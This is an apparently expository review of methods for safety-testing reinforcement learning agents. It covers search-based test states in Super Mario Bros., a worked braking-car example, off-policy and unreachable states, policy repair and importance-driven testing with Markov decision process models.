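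In Super Mario Bros., the search took a few minutes on an ordinary laptop, while training took several days on a computer cluster. A later paper, *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data* (Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues, 2024), reports average search times of 8 to 153 seconds for the first four levels of the game. The search doesn't depend on the agent, so its test states can be reused for every agent trained for the same level. This matters because, as Betten and colleagues point out, developers usually train more than one policy, and generating a new suite for each takes a lot of computation.

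These short times may not carry over to other tasks. Two actions are enough to complete most levels of Super Mario Bros., and a player who keeps running to the right is usually making progress. With ten actions and a solution 20 steps long, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences, so the search would need to merge similar states or use hints about where to look. One way to merge states is to ignore elapsed time, so that reaching the same place a second later doesn't count as a new state. The team planned further experiments only for tasks whose solutions can be found by search or by other methods suited to the task.

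The objection about missed boundary states is harder to answer. For the car, reversing the order of the actions makes the search miss them all. If the search tries braking first, then coasting, then accelerating, the car moves forward one metre at a time, stopping after each, and the search finds a path to (0,0) without a failed attempt. The path goes through the boundary states (2,1), (1,1) and (0,1), but the search never tries a bad action there, so it records none of them and produces no tests.

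A simple remedy, though it takes more computation, is for the tester to find the reference trajectory first, then try every remaining action in each of its states and search onwards from the results. Running the search several times with the actions in different orders would also help, and would produce more than one trajectory.

Restricting the search to two actions causes a related problem. The search labels a state as a boundary state if one of these actions leads to a dead end, but an agent that can also run left might escape that dead end. The test is still fair, because the reference trajectory shows a way forward, but it is less critical than its label implies. The search may also miss dangers that arise only from moves it never tried.

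### Repairing a policy with failed tests

A failed test shows where an agent needs more practice. Tappler and colleagues (2024) used this information to repair a policy without retraining it from scratch. To get examples of good behaviour near the failures, they first made many variations of the reference trajectory by inserting, replacing, removing and adding actions, and kept the runs that still completed the level. This took 5,000 simulated episodes per level and needed no human player.

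The repair program selects the steps from these successful runs that are close to the states where the agent failed. The agent then trains on a mixture of these steps and its own experience. Their share of the mixture rises gradually from zero to one half so the policy does not change abruptly. The agent then trains for another 5,000 ordinary episodes. The testers rerun the test suite, and if any tests fail, they start another round of repair that covers both the old and the new failures.

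The team also made each test run short enough to end before the next boundary state, so that a failure could be traced to one dangerous situation. They replaced the agent's chosen action with a random one 1% of the time, which penalises an agent that survives only by staying very close to danger.

They tried the repair on the third and fourth levels of the game, starting from agents trained for 15,000 episodes. For comparison, they gave the same agents another 15,000 episodes of ordinary training. They repeated each procedure five times.

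On the third level, the first round of repair training reduced test failures almost to zero but did not make the agent safer. The agent still earned little reward because it kept failing at a point that no test covered. The second round added examples from around that point. The reward then rose, and the test failure rate stayed low.

On the fourth level, the first round fixed most of the original failures but caused enough new ones elsewhere to make the agent less safe overall. After the second round, only one test case still failed, in three of the five repetitions. Ordinary extra training could also reduce safety on this level, even though the agent lost reward whenever it died.

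The team also repaired an agent that had to cross a grid of three rooms without stepping in lava, after which it failed 0.62% of the tests on average. The text reports that the improvement was statistically significant, but its size is uncertain because the text gives the original failure rate as 16%, while the scale of the accompanying chart only goes up to about 3%.

These results show that failed tests can direct training where it is needed. They are weaker evidence that the repaired agents are safe, because the team used the same boundary states to choose the training examples and to judge the outcome. The hidden weakness on the third level shows that a low failure rate can be misleading when states are reused this way. Keeping some boundary states out of the repair, or taking new ones from a second search, would give a fairer test.

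### Other ways of using and choosing tests

In *Bridging the Gap Between Models in RL*, Tappler and Lorber (2024) drew test states from a larger part of the environment, using a learned, simplified Markov decision process of Super Mario Bros. to select test cases. Careful selection found more failures, but the tests that found them did not necessarily activate more of the agent's neural network. This is evidence against using *neuron coverage*, the share of a network's units that a test suite activates, to measure the suite's thoroughness.

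*Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics* (2024) extends this kind of model to environments with continuous values, such as positions and speeds, by grouping similar states together. Tests based on the models revealed significant differences in failure rate between the two agents in a pair. *Test Where Decisions Matter* (2024) ranks states by how much the choice of action affects safety.

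Papers from 2025 and 2026 still use tests to improve agents, but mostly find their test states in other ways. *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs* (Eniser, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests agents whose states are images, and looks for bugs in general performance, not only in safety. *Testing and Improving RL Policies via Rule Learning* (Lopez-Miguel, Tappler and Bartocci, 2026) derives readable rules from an agent's behaviour, such as "go south if there is food to the south". It then extends the rule to other directions using knowledge of the game, and looks for weaknesses in the policy with these general rules.

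He et al. take their safety tests from CureFuzz, a program that repeatedly changes the starting situation to find a wide range of crashes. Gross et al. describe search-based testing in general as a search for situations in which the agent under test fails. The 2022 method instead searches for a solution to the task, without running the agent. The test states are therefore the same for every agent, which makes failure rates easier to compare, but the search can't focus on a particular agent's weaknesses.

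## Whether test states must lie on the reference trajectory

*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* keeps every test in its interval suite on the reference trajectory because failures in unrecoverable states provide no information about the agent, and no state on a path that reached the goal is unrecoverable. These premises show that lying on the trajectory is sufficient for a fair test (one that some policy could pass), but not that it is necessary. In the small car example, 40 of the 44 states are recoverable, so a reference trajectory with eight states leaves out 32 recoverable states.

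Even a boundary state can have several safe actions. From (5,2), braking leads to (4,1) and coasting leads to (3,2), but a reference trajectory follows only one of these routes.

A reference trajectory also has to reach the goal, which is more than a safety test requires. A state is a fair place to start if some run from it avoids a violation for the length of the test. For example, if a car parks 4 metres from the wall without finishing its task, its run still shows that a crash was avoidable from every state along the way.

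On the dry road, every recoverable state that the car can reach lies on some safe trajectory, because the car can drive there and then brake. The restriction therefore comes from using only one trajectory, since a rule that allowed test states on any safe trajectory would exclude none of these states.

### What one success proves in a random environment

When outcomes are random, a reference trajectory shows only that success is possible, so a state on it can still be a poor test. If the best achievable safety B(s) is 0.2, even a perfect agent fails 80% of the tests there. If a tester considers an agent equally likely to be perfect or to succeed half as often as a perfect one, a single failure raises the probability that it is the worse agent only from 50% to 53%.

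The trajectory does provide a lower bound on B(s). If a tester replays the remaining actions from state sₜ, the probability of repeating the recorded run exactly is the product of its transition probabilities. The best policy does at least as well, so

B(sₜ) ≥ T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) · T(sₜ₊₂ | sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) · … · T(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁)

where sₙ is the goal. On the icy road, the recorded run from (4,3) brakes successfully three times, which gives a lower bound of 0.7³, or 0.34. The true value is 0.45, because the best policy brakes in (1,1) instead of coasting and so gets a second attempt if the first one fails. The bound can also be very low. If the run depends on three outcomes that each had a probability of 0.1, it guarantees only 0.001.

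### The suites applied to the car

Testing only states on the reference trajectory can miss failures even on the dry road, where nothing is random. The example agent brakes at a distance of 4 or less and otherwise accelerates. It passes from all eight states on the fast trajectory that the accelerate-first search found, but it crashes from (5,2), which is not on that trajectory. An interval suite on this trajectory would therefore miss the crash, however wide the interval.

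A slower reference trajectory would reveal the agent's unsafe behavior. Suppose the car accelerates once, keeps a speed of 1 all the way to the wall and then brakes. It passes through (7,1). If the agent takes over there, it accelerates twice, reaches (2,3) and can no longer stop. But (7,1) is five steps before (2,1), the first boundary state on this trajectory, so an interval suite needs w = 5 to include (7,1).

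In practice, the interval might have to be even wider. A search that tries coasting first, then accelerating, then braking finds this slow trajectory. Its attempts fail only in (0,1), so that is the only boundary state it records, and (7,1) comes seven steps before it.

The table compares the example agent with an agent that always brakes, which never crashes from a recoverable state.

| Where the tests start | Valid tests | Failures of the example agent | Failures of the always-braking agent |
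|---|---|---|---|
| Every state on the fast trajectory | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Every state on the slow trajectory | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Action-coverage suite with k = 1 on the fast trajectory | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Every recoverable state | 40 | 7 | 0 |

The action-coverage suite finds (5,2) only because it leaves the reference trajectory, which conflicts with the argument for staying on it. The paper does not discuss this conflict, so this comparison is an analysis of the method, not a result the paper reports. The always-braking agent fails only the three tests that start in unrecoverable states, which the example agent also fails.

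Excluding the three hopeless tests makes the difference between the two agents clearer, lowering their failure rates from 40% and 30% to 14% and 0%. In Super Mario Bros., nobody counted how many action-coverage tests were hopeless, so a high failure rate in that suite is weaker evidence against an agent than the same rate in the interval suite.

### On-policy, off-policy and unreachable states

*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes *unreachable* states from on-policy and off-policy states. Unreachable states are valid in the environment, but no policy can get to them from the normal starting states.

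An unreachable state is one the agent can't get into, whereas an unrecoverable state is one it can't get out of without a violation. If the car always starts in (10,0), it can't reach (5,3), because it can't build up that much speed in 5 metres. That state is still recoverable, since a car placed there can stop. The car can easily reach (2,3), but that state is unrecoverable.

The table applies the three groups to the example agent.

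| Group | States | Unrecoverable states | Bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Off-policy | 27 | 4 | 3 |
| Unreachable | 10 | 0 | 4 |

The zero in the first row is expected because, in an environment without randomness, an agent that takes over in the middle of its own normal run repeats the rest of that run. If the run is safe, so is every test that starts on it. Six of the eight states on the fast reference trajectory are on-policy for this agent, so six of the tests were bound to pass. On the slow trajectory, only three of the twelve states are on-policy. A reference trajectory is therefore more useful the more it differs from the agent's own route, but a search that never runs the agent cannot ensure this difference.

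Witty and colleagues tried out their groups on Amidar, an Atari game similar to Pac-Man. The player earns points for each line segment of a grid that they cross for the first time, and the episode ends when one of five enemies touches them. The team reached off-policy states in three ways:

- Four people played 30 games each, and the agent took over from a selection of their games.
- The agent took over from another trained agent.
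- The agent played normally, made 10 or 20 random moves, and then continued.

In each case, the agent took over after 100, 200 and so on up to 900 steps.

To create unreachable states, the team built its own version of the game and made one of five changes before play began. They removed one to four enemies, moved one enemy along its path, added a line segment, marked up to four segments as already crossed, or started the player in a random place.

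The agent did worst after the last two of these changes. It mostly stood still, and the episode often ended before it had crossed any segments. In one example, marking a single segment as crossed cut the agent's reward to about a tenth, even though this brought the player closer to finishing the level.

The team trained new agents on each changed version to find out whether good play was still possible. These agents earned 77% of the normal reward with segments already crossed and 90% from random starting positions, so the original agent's poor play was avoidable. With enemies removed, the newly trained agent earned only 14%, so one could learn little about the original agent from a low score in that version. These results measure reward, so a safety test would have to count collisions with enemies separately.

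Unreachable states can make the cause of a failure easier to find than off-policy ones, because a tester can create them by changing one thing about the game and leaving the rest alone. When an agent takes over from a human player, many things differ at once from what it is used to, so a tester can't tell which of them caused a failure.

### How agents fail on other agents' routes

Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, share the concern behind the 2022 argument. They test an agent only in "controllable" states because some states are unrecoverable. They run other well-trained agents, which they call strangers, and take test states from the middle of the strangers' best runs. Each test state therefore lies on a successful trajectory, but the tester can use many trajectories from different strangers and runs.

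One study trained 160 agents to control four simulated robots. Each agent that supplied states for testing other agents produced 200 runs, and the study took five states from each of the 100 runs with the highest reward. A test failed if the simulator ended the run early, for instance because the robot fell over.

The table shows results for states taken from stranger agents trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common method that learns from the current policy's own runs. SAC (soft actor-critic) is another method, which also rewards varied behaviour during training.

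| Robot | Strangers from their own states | Other PPO agents | SAC agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 3.9% | 81.6% | 48.8% |
| Walker, with two legs | 0.0% | 70.1% | 14.5% |
| Hopper, with one leg | 0.9% | 56.5% | 23.8% |
| Ant, with four legs | 1.0% | 3.5% | 2.6% |

In the first column of results, the strangers almost never failed when they continued from the test states, so a good agent could reliably have passed. This check matters because the test states came from the strangers' best runs, some of which might have succeeded by chance.

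Each humanoid agent held its upper body in its own posture, and an agent that started from a state reached by a different agent had to change the posture without losing its balance. Lan and colleagues trained new SAC agents that sometimes started from states they had visited earlier in training. This gave them practice in unfamiliar states and reduced the failure rate on other SAC agents' humanoid states from 38.0% to 5.8%, which is further evidence that the failures were avoidable.

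*Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) offers an explanation for why a good agent can fail when it takes a different route through a familiar environment. In one example, an agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a maze and has to go to the exit of the same colour. At first, it needs to remember the signal. Once it always takes the upper path after one colour and the lower path after the other, it can choose the exit from its position alone and forget the signal.

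Suau and colleagues tested agents by putting ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agents slip from one path to the other. PPO agents then often chose the wrong exit. They got worse at this test as training continued, although they still did well in the original maze. Agents that learned from a store of earlier experience had the same problem when the store held 10,000 steps, but not when it held 100,000.

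An agent with such a habit passes every test on its usual paths. A reference trajectory reveals the habit only if it happens to differ from those paths in the right way. The mazes were deliberately simple, and the paper does not establish how often the effect occurs in realistic tasks. *Breaking Habits* (2025) lists five studies that report evidence of the effect, including the one by Lan and colleagues.

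### Small errors on an expert's route

Research on imitation learning, in which an agent learns by copying an expert, had already found a related problem. The agent trains on states the expert visits, but its mistakes lead it into states the expert never showed it. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss in performance can grow with the square of the episode's length.

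The square comes from two factors of the episode length T. Suppose the agent's average error rate per step on the expert's states is e, so it makes e·T errors per episode on average. In the worst case, all of this error falls on the first step, so the agent errs there with probability e·T. If it has never learned to recover, it may then act wrongly for the whole episode, which gives e·T² wrong steps on average. With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, that is 10 wrong steps per episode, compared with 0.1 for an agent that always recovers at once.

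This is a worst case. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) proves that, with a suitable training objective and under certain conditions, the loss need not grow with the length of the episode. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) nevertheless measured strong growth in agents that copied an expert's recorded behaviour in simulated robot tasks. It suggests that the main cause may be that the agent cannot represent the expert's policy, in which case more recordings would not solve the problem. Growth was weaker with DAgger (*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, 2010), which also trains the agent in states it reaches through its own actions.

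Checking single decisions along a reference trajectory can miss failures that occur away from it. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) notes that matching an expert on the expert's own trajectories shows only that the agent agrees with the expert near them. An agent could choose the right action in 99.9% of the reference states and still be unable to recover from its first mistake.

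This problem affects the tests in the 2022 paper less, because the agent acts for 40 steps after it takes over. The agent fails the test if it makes a mistake and can't recover. These tests still miss states that the agent would reach only if something else interfered. The example car never coasts in (7,2), so none of its runs from the fast trajectory enters (5,2). But if the accelerator failed to respond once in a hundred attempts, the car would sometimes coast in (7,2) against the agent's choice, and it would crash on about 1% of its trips.

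### Objections to testing elsewhere

Some off-trajectory states are not worth testing. Four of the example agent's seven bugs are in states that a car starting in (10,0) can never reach, so leaving them unfixed would harm no one. A more extreme example is a screen of random pixels, which corresponds to no state of the game, so Witty and colleagues would not expect any game-playing agent to do well on it.

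But whether a state is unreachable depends on the list of starting states, and a simulator's list may be too short. If a human driver can switch the agent on while the car is moving, (5,3) is a possible starting state and the bug there matters. Lan and colleagues give the similar example of a self-driving system that takes over from a human mid-journey. The tester should therefore be able to explain how the agent would reach a test state, whether through its own actions, a disturbance, a faulty part or a handover.

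A second objection is that an agent may not need to act well in states it never enters. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explore-Go* that an agent which acts optimally in every state the optimal policy visits already earns the highest possible reward. For an agent with one fixed task, they call learning to act optimally anywhere else "a wasted effort" that may use up part of the network's capacity. By the same reasoning, a developer could ignore a failed test in a state that the agent never enters.

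The reasoning assumes that the agent follows the optimal policy exactly and that nothing pushes it off course, but safety tests exist largely because neither is certain. The same paper also reports that practice in apparently irrelevant states can help elsewhere. Among agents trained on four small mazes with different background colours, those that began each episode with random exploration coped much better with a new colour, probably because they had learned to ignore the background. On a benchmark of 16 video games, the method seemed to help in three, do harm in two and make no clear difference in the other eleven.

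Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) added random moves to an agent's training data in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*. The agent did slightly better in new mazes, but its estimates of future reward became less accurate. Because training on off-policy states can have this side effect, a failure in such a state is a reason to look at how the agent could get there, but not always a reason to retrain it.

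### Unrecoverable states and the severity of a crash

Unrecoverable states become informative once the tester also records the impact speed. From (2,3), the car crashes at speed 1 if it keeps braking and at speed 3 if it coasts, so coasting gives the impact nine times the kinetic energy.

To judge such a result, the tester needs a lowest achievable harm, which plays the same role as best achievable safety. Let H(s) be the lowest average impact speed that any policy can achieve from state s. It is v for a crash at speed v and 0 for a car that has stopped safely, and elsewhere

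H(s) = minₐ Σ T(s′ | s, a) · H(s′)

On the dry road, H(s) is 1 in (0,2) and (2,3), and 2 in (0,3) and (1,3). The example agent brakes in all four states and achieves the lowest possible impact speed in each. An agent that always accelerates hits the wall at speed 3 every time. Both agents fail all four tests in a pass-or-fail suite, but comparing their impact speeds shows that the braking agent limits the damage.

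In Super Mario Bros., the agents lost the same 25 points however they died, so they had no incentive to make a failure less severe. For an agent trained this way, a low impact speed may only be a side effect of what it learned in states where braking still helped.

A tester who can read the agent's value estimate, its prediction of future reward, can use a hopeless state to check whether the agent has recognised the danger. The reward it earns can't show this if no policy can earn more than zero there. Witty and colleagues suggest comparing the estimate with the reward that follows. An agent that predicts a high reward just before an unavoidable crash has not recognised the danger. Their own agent consistently overestimated its future reward in off-policy and unreachable states.

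### Conditions for a test state

For a pass-or-fail safety test, a state should meet four conditions:

- Some policy can pass the test from there. If chance plays a part, the tester also needs an estimate of how often the best policy would pass.
- Some policy can fail within the length of the test.
- The agent could get there, through its own actions or through an event that the tester can name.
- The agent's normal runs don't already cover the state.

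A reference trajectory guarantees that some policy can pass the test, and it shows how an agent could reach the state. It doesn't guarantee the other two conditions. If the tester measures severity, an unrecoverable state is also suitable, as long as some policies do less harm there than others.

The tester can start from the reference trajectory and leave it by changing one action at a time. For the car's fast trajectory, this leads to seven new states. No policy can pass from (1,3) or (0,2), which the tester can discover by searching further from each. The example agent's normal run already ends in (1,0). The remaining four states, (9,0), (8,1), (6,1) and (5,2), meet all four conditions, and the agent crashes from (5,2).

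## Ranking states by how much the decision matters

The search for a reference trajectory works without a model of the environment. Testers who have a Markov decision process that lists every state and gives the probability of every outcome can compare all the actions in all the states before they run the agent. In *Test Where Decisions Matter*, Pranger and colleagues use such a model to rank states by how much a single decision can change the chance of staying safe. Their method, importance-driven testing, tests the policy in the highest-ranked states first.

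### The rank of a state

The calculation starts from the best achievable safety B(s), the highest probability of avoiding every unsafe state from s. For an action a in that state, let

B(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) · B(s′)

This is the probability of staying safe if the agent takes action a now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. The rank of the state is the difference between its safest and its least safe action:

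rank(s) = maxₐ B(s, a) − minₐ B(s, a)

In the boundary state (5,3) of the small car example, braking on the dry road leads to (3,2), where the car can still stop, so braking has value 1. Coasting and accelerating both lead to (2,3), where the car can no longer stop, so they have value 0. The rank is 1 − 0 = 1, the highest possible. In the unrecoverable state (2,3), braking leads to (0,2), from which the car can't stop either, and the other two actions make it hit the wall immediately. All three actions have value 0, so the rank is 0.

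Every unrecoverable state has rank 0 for the same reason, so the tester doesn't need a reference trajectory to avoid such states. States with plenty of room also have rank 0, because the agent can recover from any single action. On the dry road, the 12 boundary states have rank 1 and the other 32 states have rank 0.

The calculation has to cover enough future steps. Over a single step, braking in (2,3) seems safe because the car has not hit the wall yet, so the state gets rank 1. Over two or more steps, the rank is 0.

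On the icy road, where braking works only 70% of the time, the ranks vary more. The parked car at (0,0) has rank 1, because standing still is certain to be safe and accelerating is certain to cause a crash. The rank is 0.95 at (5,2), 0.58 at (5,3) and only 0.34 at (3,3), the most dangerous of these four states. A state's rank can't exceed the best chance of staying safe from there, so a state where a crash is almost unavoidable always ranks low.

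### Looking up decisions and fixing them

Importance-driven testing repeats four steps:

1. Compute an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of safety for every state.
2. Rank the states.
3. Look up which action the policy under test takes in the highest-ranked states.
4. Delete all other actions in those states from the model.

Both estimates use the policy's real decisions wherever the tester has looked them up. Everywhere else, the optimistic estimate assumes the best possible action and the pessimistic one assumes the worst. The two estimates therefore move closer together each round. A state counts as safe once its pessimistic estimate reaches the required probability, and as failing once its optimistic estimate falls below that probability. The procedure stops when the two estimates are nearly equal in every state, or when the tester has used up the test budget.

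The table shows the procedure applied to the example agent, which brakes when the distance is 4 or less and otherwise accelerates. The safety rule is to avoid a crash with certainty on the dry road. In each round, the tester looks up the agent's action in every state with rank 1.

| Round | Decisions looked up | Safe states | Failing states | Undecided states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 4 | 40 |
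| 1 | 12 | 23 | 6 | 15 |
| 2 | 5 | 26 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 33 | 11 | 0 |

The first round covers the boundary states and exposes both of the agent's faults, accelerating in (5,2) and (5,3). With these decisions fixed in the model, a car that enters either state is certain to crash. States that lead there, such as (7,1) and (8,2), were not boundary states before but have rank 1 in the second round. The failing region keeps growing backwards until it contains all seven bugs and the four unrecoverable states.

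The tester looked up 22 decisions, and the procedure proved 18 of the 22 untested states safe. One of them is (1,0), where the car stands 1 metre from the wall and can either stay there or accelerate to (0,1). The tester has already seen that the agent brakes in (0,1), which takes it to (0,0), and that it stays put in (0,0), so it can't crash whatever it does in (1,0).

A safe agent needs fewer tests. For an agent that always brakes, testing the first 12 decisions is enough to prove that all 40 recoverable states are safe, because only boundary states have actions that lead out of the recoverable states.

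The ranking does not depend on whether the agent can reach a state. For example, the unreachable state (5,3) is among the highest-ranked states in the first round. A tester who only cares about reachable states can remove the others from the model before ranking.

### Results in a gridworld and for a drone

Pranger and colleagues first tried the method on a 7 × 7 grid where an agent had to reach a goal without touching lava. The agent could face four directions, which gave 196 states. Slippery tiles surrounded the lava, and an agent that moved forward on one of them reached the tile ahead only a third of the time. The safety objective was to avoid the lava with probability 1.

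For one policy, the procedure sorted all 196 states into 145 safe and 51 failing ones after looking up only 33 decisions. Choosing states at random with the same model required looking up almost every decision. Ordinary random testing, which ran the policy for 10 steps from random states, found only a few of the failing states.

Some of the 51 failing states are not bugs, because no policy can meet the objective in them. For instance, the agent may slip into the lava whatever it does.

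The team made this distinction in a larger test, in which a drone had to fly to a goal in the wind without hitting a building or leaving the area. The model had 25,517 states, and the drone had to stay safe with a probability of at least 0.95. The team tested one policy for each of five levels of wind noise. The table shows the number of states where the policy missed the objective but another policy could have met it, and how long the analysis took.

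| Noise level | States with avoidable failures | Minutes, ranked states | Minutes, random states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 4.5 | 29.9 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 5.3 | 37.1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 21.1 | 42.8 |
| 0.75 | 15 | 23.1 | 47.4 |
| 1.0 | 775 | 40.4 | 66.9 |

The failures at the two highest noise levels are notable because other researchers had designed these policies specifically to be safe. Ranking the states made the analysis almost seven times faster at the lowest noise level but less than twice as fast at the highest.

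The drone results also show that a plain failure count can be misleading. At noise level 0.75, random testing produced an average of 613 failed tests on a budget of 50,000 queries. If every state was equally likely to be the start of a test, the 15 states with avoidable failures would have come up only about 30 times. In that case, most of the 613 failures must have come from states where no policy could meet the objective, or from bad luck in states where the policy did meet it.

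### Training start states

The gridworld policy with 51 failing states had started every training episode from the same position, and it failed in an area around the lava. The team trained another policy with the same method, but started each episode in a random state. The procedure finished after one round and verified this policy in every state where safety was possible.

A likely reason is that the second agent had more practice near the lava. Both agents trained for 500,000 steps in episodes of at most 100 steps, so each had at least 5,000 episodes. The second agent's starts were spread over 196 states, which gave it about 25 or more from each, including those next to the lava. The first agent could only reach the lava by moving there from its starting position, and the training schedule reduced the share of its moves that were random from 70% to 1%. Lan, Zhang and Hsieh's results with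 robots are consistent with this, since the agents that sometimes began training in states they had visited earlier coped better with unfamiliar ones.

But varied starts don't guarantee a good policy. Pranger and colleagues also adapted their method to test performance by replacing the probability of staying safe with the expected reward. They trained two policies to drive to the Sagrada Família on a simplified map of Barcelona with 426 states, starting training episodes for both in random states. One behaved optimally everywhere, but the other made wrong decisions at several crossings. With only one or two policies per condition, these experiments can't show how large the effect of the starting states usually is.

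Knowing where an agent started during training still helps a tester, because an agent that always started in the same place is more likely to have weaknesses away from its usual route.

### Testing clusters of similar states

The largest experiment used Skiing, an Atari game in which the player steers between trees and poles. The model had about 2.2 million states, each consisting of the skier's position, tilt and speed. Looking up the policy's decision in every important state would have taken a long time, so the team grouped similar states with a rank above 0.8 into clusters. They ran the policy from a random 20% of the states in each cluster, and counted the whole cluster as failing if any of these runs failed and as safe otherwise.

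Clustering reduced the number of tests by up to a factor of 5, with an average cluster size of 25. The running time fell by only about a third, from 127 to 86 minutes, because computing the estimates also takes time. The policy collided only when it started too close to an obstacle.

Larger clusters needed more tests than smaller ones. When a cluster is large, a single failed run marks more states as failing, so the procedure has to run more tests around that larger region.

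Testing only some of the states in a cluster can also miss a failure. If the policy fails from 1 of the 25 states in a cluster and the tester tries 5 of them, the chance of missing the failure is 80%. If it fails from 5 of the 25, the chance of missing all five is still 29%. The tester therefore runs fewer tests but loses the formal guarantee, and the loss is greatest when the policy behaves differently across states in the same cluster.

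### What the guarantee depends on

The proof holds only for the environment that the model describes. With a dry-road model, 12 decisions are enough to prove that an agent which always brakes is safe in all 40 recoverable states. If the real road is icy, the same agent crashes from (3,3) in 66% of runs, even though the dry-road calculation was correct.

The method also needs a deterministic policy, one that always takes the same action in the same state. Otherwise, the tester can't keep one action and delete the rest. Pranger and colleagues plan to extend the method to policies that choose actions at random. Until then, a tester could make such a policy always take its most likely action, but the result would apply only to the altered policy. Memory also makes the method harder to apply, since a model for testing the Super Mario Bros. agents would have to include the last four frames of the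 game in each state.

The size of the policy's neural network matters less. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) describes tools that analyse the policy together with a safety property, and notes that guarantees have become harder to provide as policies have grown. Importance-driven testing only looks up the policy's actions, so a larger network slows each lookup but doesn't complicate the proof.

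The size of the environment is a harder limit, because the computer has to store a value for every state. For example, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) computed tables of permitted actions for a car on a motorway in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Adding a third lane increased the table from 3,553 entries to 232,216, about 65 times as many.

Rieder and colleagues, who include Pranger and Könighofer, use this kind of risk analysis to block an agent's unsafe actions and to explain why. They sort states into four groups:

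- In a safe state, every action keeps the risk of a violation below a limit that the user sets.
- In a critical state, some actions do and others don't.
- In a dangerous state, every action exceeds the limit.
- In an unsafe state, the violation has already happened.

With a limit of zero, the car on the dry road has 28 safe, 12 critical and 4 dangerous states, and the critical states are the boundary states. On ice, the classification depends on the limit. If the user accepts a 10% risk, (5,2) is critical but (3,3) is dangerous, so a tester who chose only critical states would omit (3,3). Importance-driven testing would include it with a low rank.

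The main contribution of the 2026 paper is a short description of which states belong to each group, in the form of a decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions about the state). In one example, a state is critical because an obstacle is between 3 and 10 metres away. For the three-lane motorway, a tree with 57 nodes sorts all the states into their groups. The paper doesn't use the trees to choose tests, but a tester could use one to check whether the critical states in the model are ones where the decision would plausibly matter.

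### Learned models

Many environments have no written model, so the tester would have to learn one from recorded runs. Pranger and colleagues list this as future work. *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics* shows how it can work. The method groups similar states and estimates the probability of moving from one group to another. It then computes the policy most likely to complete the task under this model, runs that policy in the real environment and uses the new data to improve the model. Some of these policies earned more reward than trained agents.

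That is good evidence that the models are accurate along successful routes. But a tester needs them to be accurate near failures, and data from successful runs may contain few failures.

In *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025) combine a learned model with tests. The model is a graph that groups states from recorded runs and shows how the policy moves between the groups. A program called a model checker then calculates whether the policy is likely enough to reach its goal without entering an unsafe group. If the program finds no violation, the policy may still be unsafe because the recordings may have missed something, so they start new runs from the recorded states with the highest estimated risk and steer them towards unfamiliar situations. In two navigation tasks and a simulation of insulin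 dosing, this found more violations than the methods they compared it with.

They rank states by how much harm the model predicts, so an unrecoverable state can come first, whereas importance-driven testing would put it last. The search also records a violation when a learned estimate of risk exceeds a limit, even if no accident has happened. A tester would therefore need to confirm each violation in the simulator and check that another policy could have avoided it. Violations found in the graph need the same checks. Le and colleagues treat them as proof that the policy is unsafe, but a path through the graph can combine parts of different runs into one that the real agent could never follow.

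Errors in a learned model can also make a dangerous state look harmless. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) warns that a model that predicts the future from images can "hallucinate" in unfamiliar situations and give overly optimistic safety estimates. In the car example, suppose the model has seen few fast cars close to the wall and wrongly predicts that braking in (2,3) stops the car in time. Accelerating in (5,3) then looks as safe as braking, so the rank of (5,3) falls from 1 to 0. The example agent brakes in (2,3), and all seven of its bugs lead through that state, so this single error would make the procedure declare all seven safe.

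More data doesn't help if the model's input lacks the relevant information. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) distinguishes cases where the observations don't reveal whether a violation is happening from cases where they do but aren't enough to predict one reliably. For example, if ice looks like a wet road in camera images, a model trained on those images can't predict when the brakes will fail.

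Opinions differ on how useful learned models can be. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) describes learning an accurate model as computationally infeasible as environments become more complex. By contrast, *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) computes a form of best achievable safety inside a model learned from camera images, to prevent failures that are hard to describe in a simulator. A tester could rank states by these safety values to decide where to test first, but would have to judge the agent by running it in the real environment or a trusted simulator.

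### Rankings without a model

A tester can also estimate importance from runs alone. *Ranking Policy Decisions* (2020), which importance-driven testing builds on, applies a statistical technique that programmers use to find faulty lines of code. The method runs a policy many times with small changes to its decisions, then ranks the decisions by comparing successful runs with failed ones. To check the ranking, the researchers kept only the policy's most important decisions and used a default action everywhere else. The simplified policies performed about as well as the originals. The ranking covers only states that occur in the runs, so it can't prove anything about other states.

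A method that needs less computation is to rank states by how strongly the agent favours its best action over its worst. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that such measures can miss critical states and flag harmless ones, with no indication of how often this happens. Missed states are the bigger problem for a safety test. If an agent hasn't learned that accelerating in (5,3) is fatal, it may rate all three actions there as equally good, and the state would then look unimportant.

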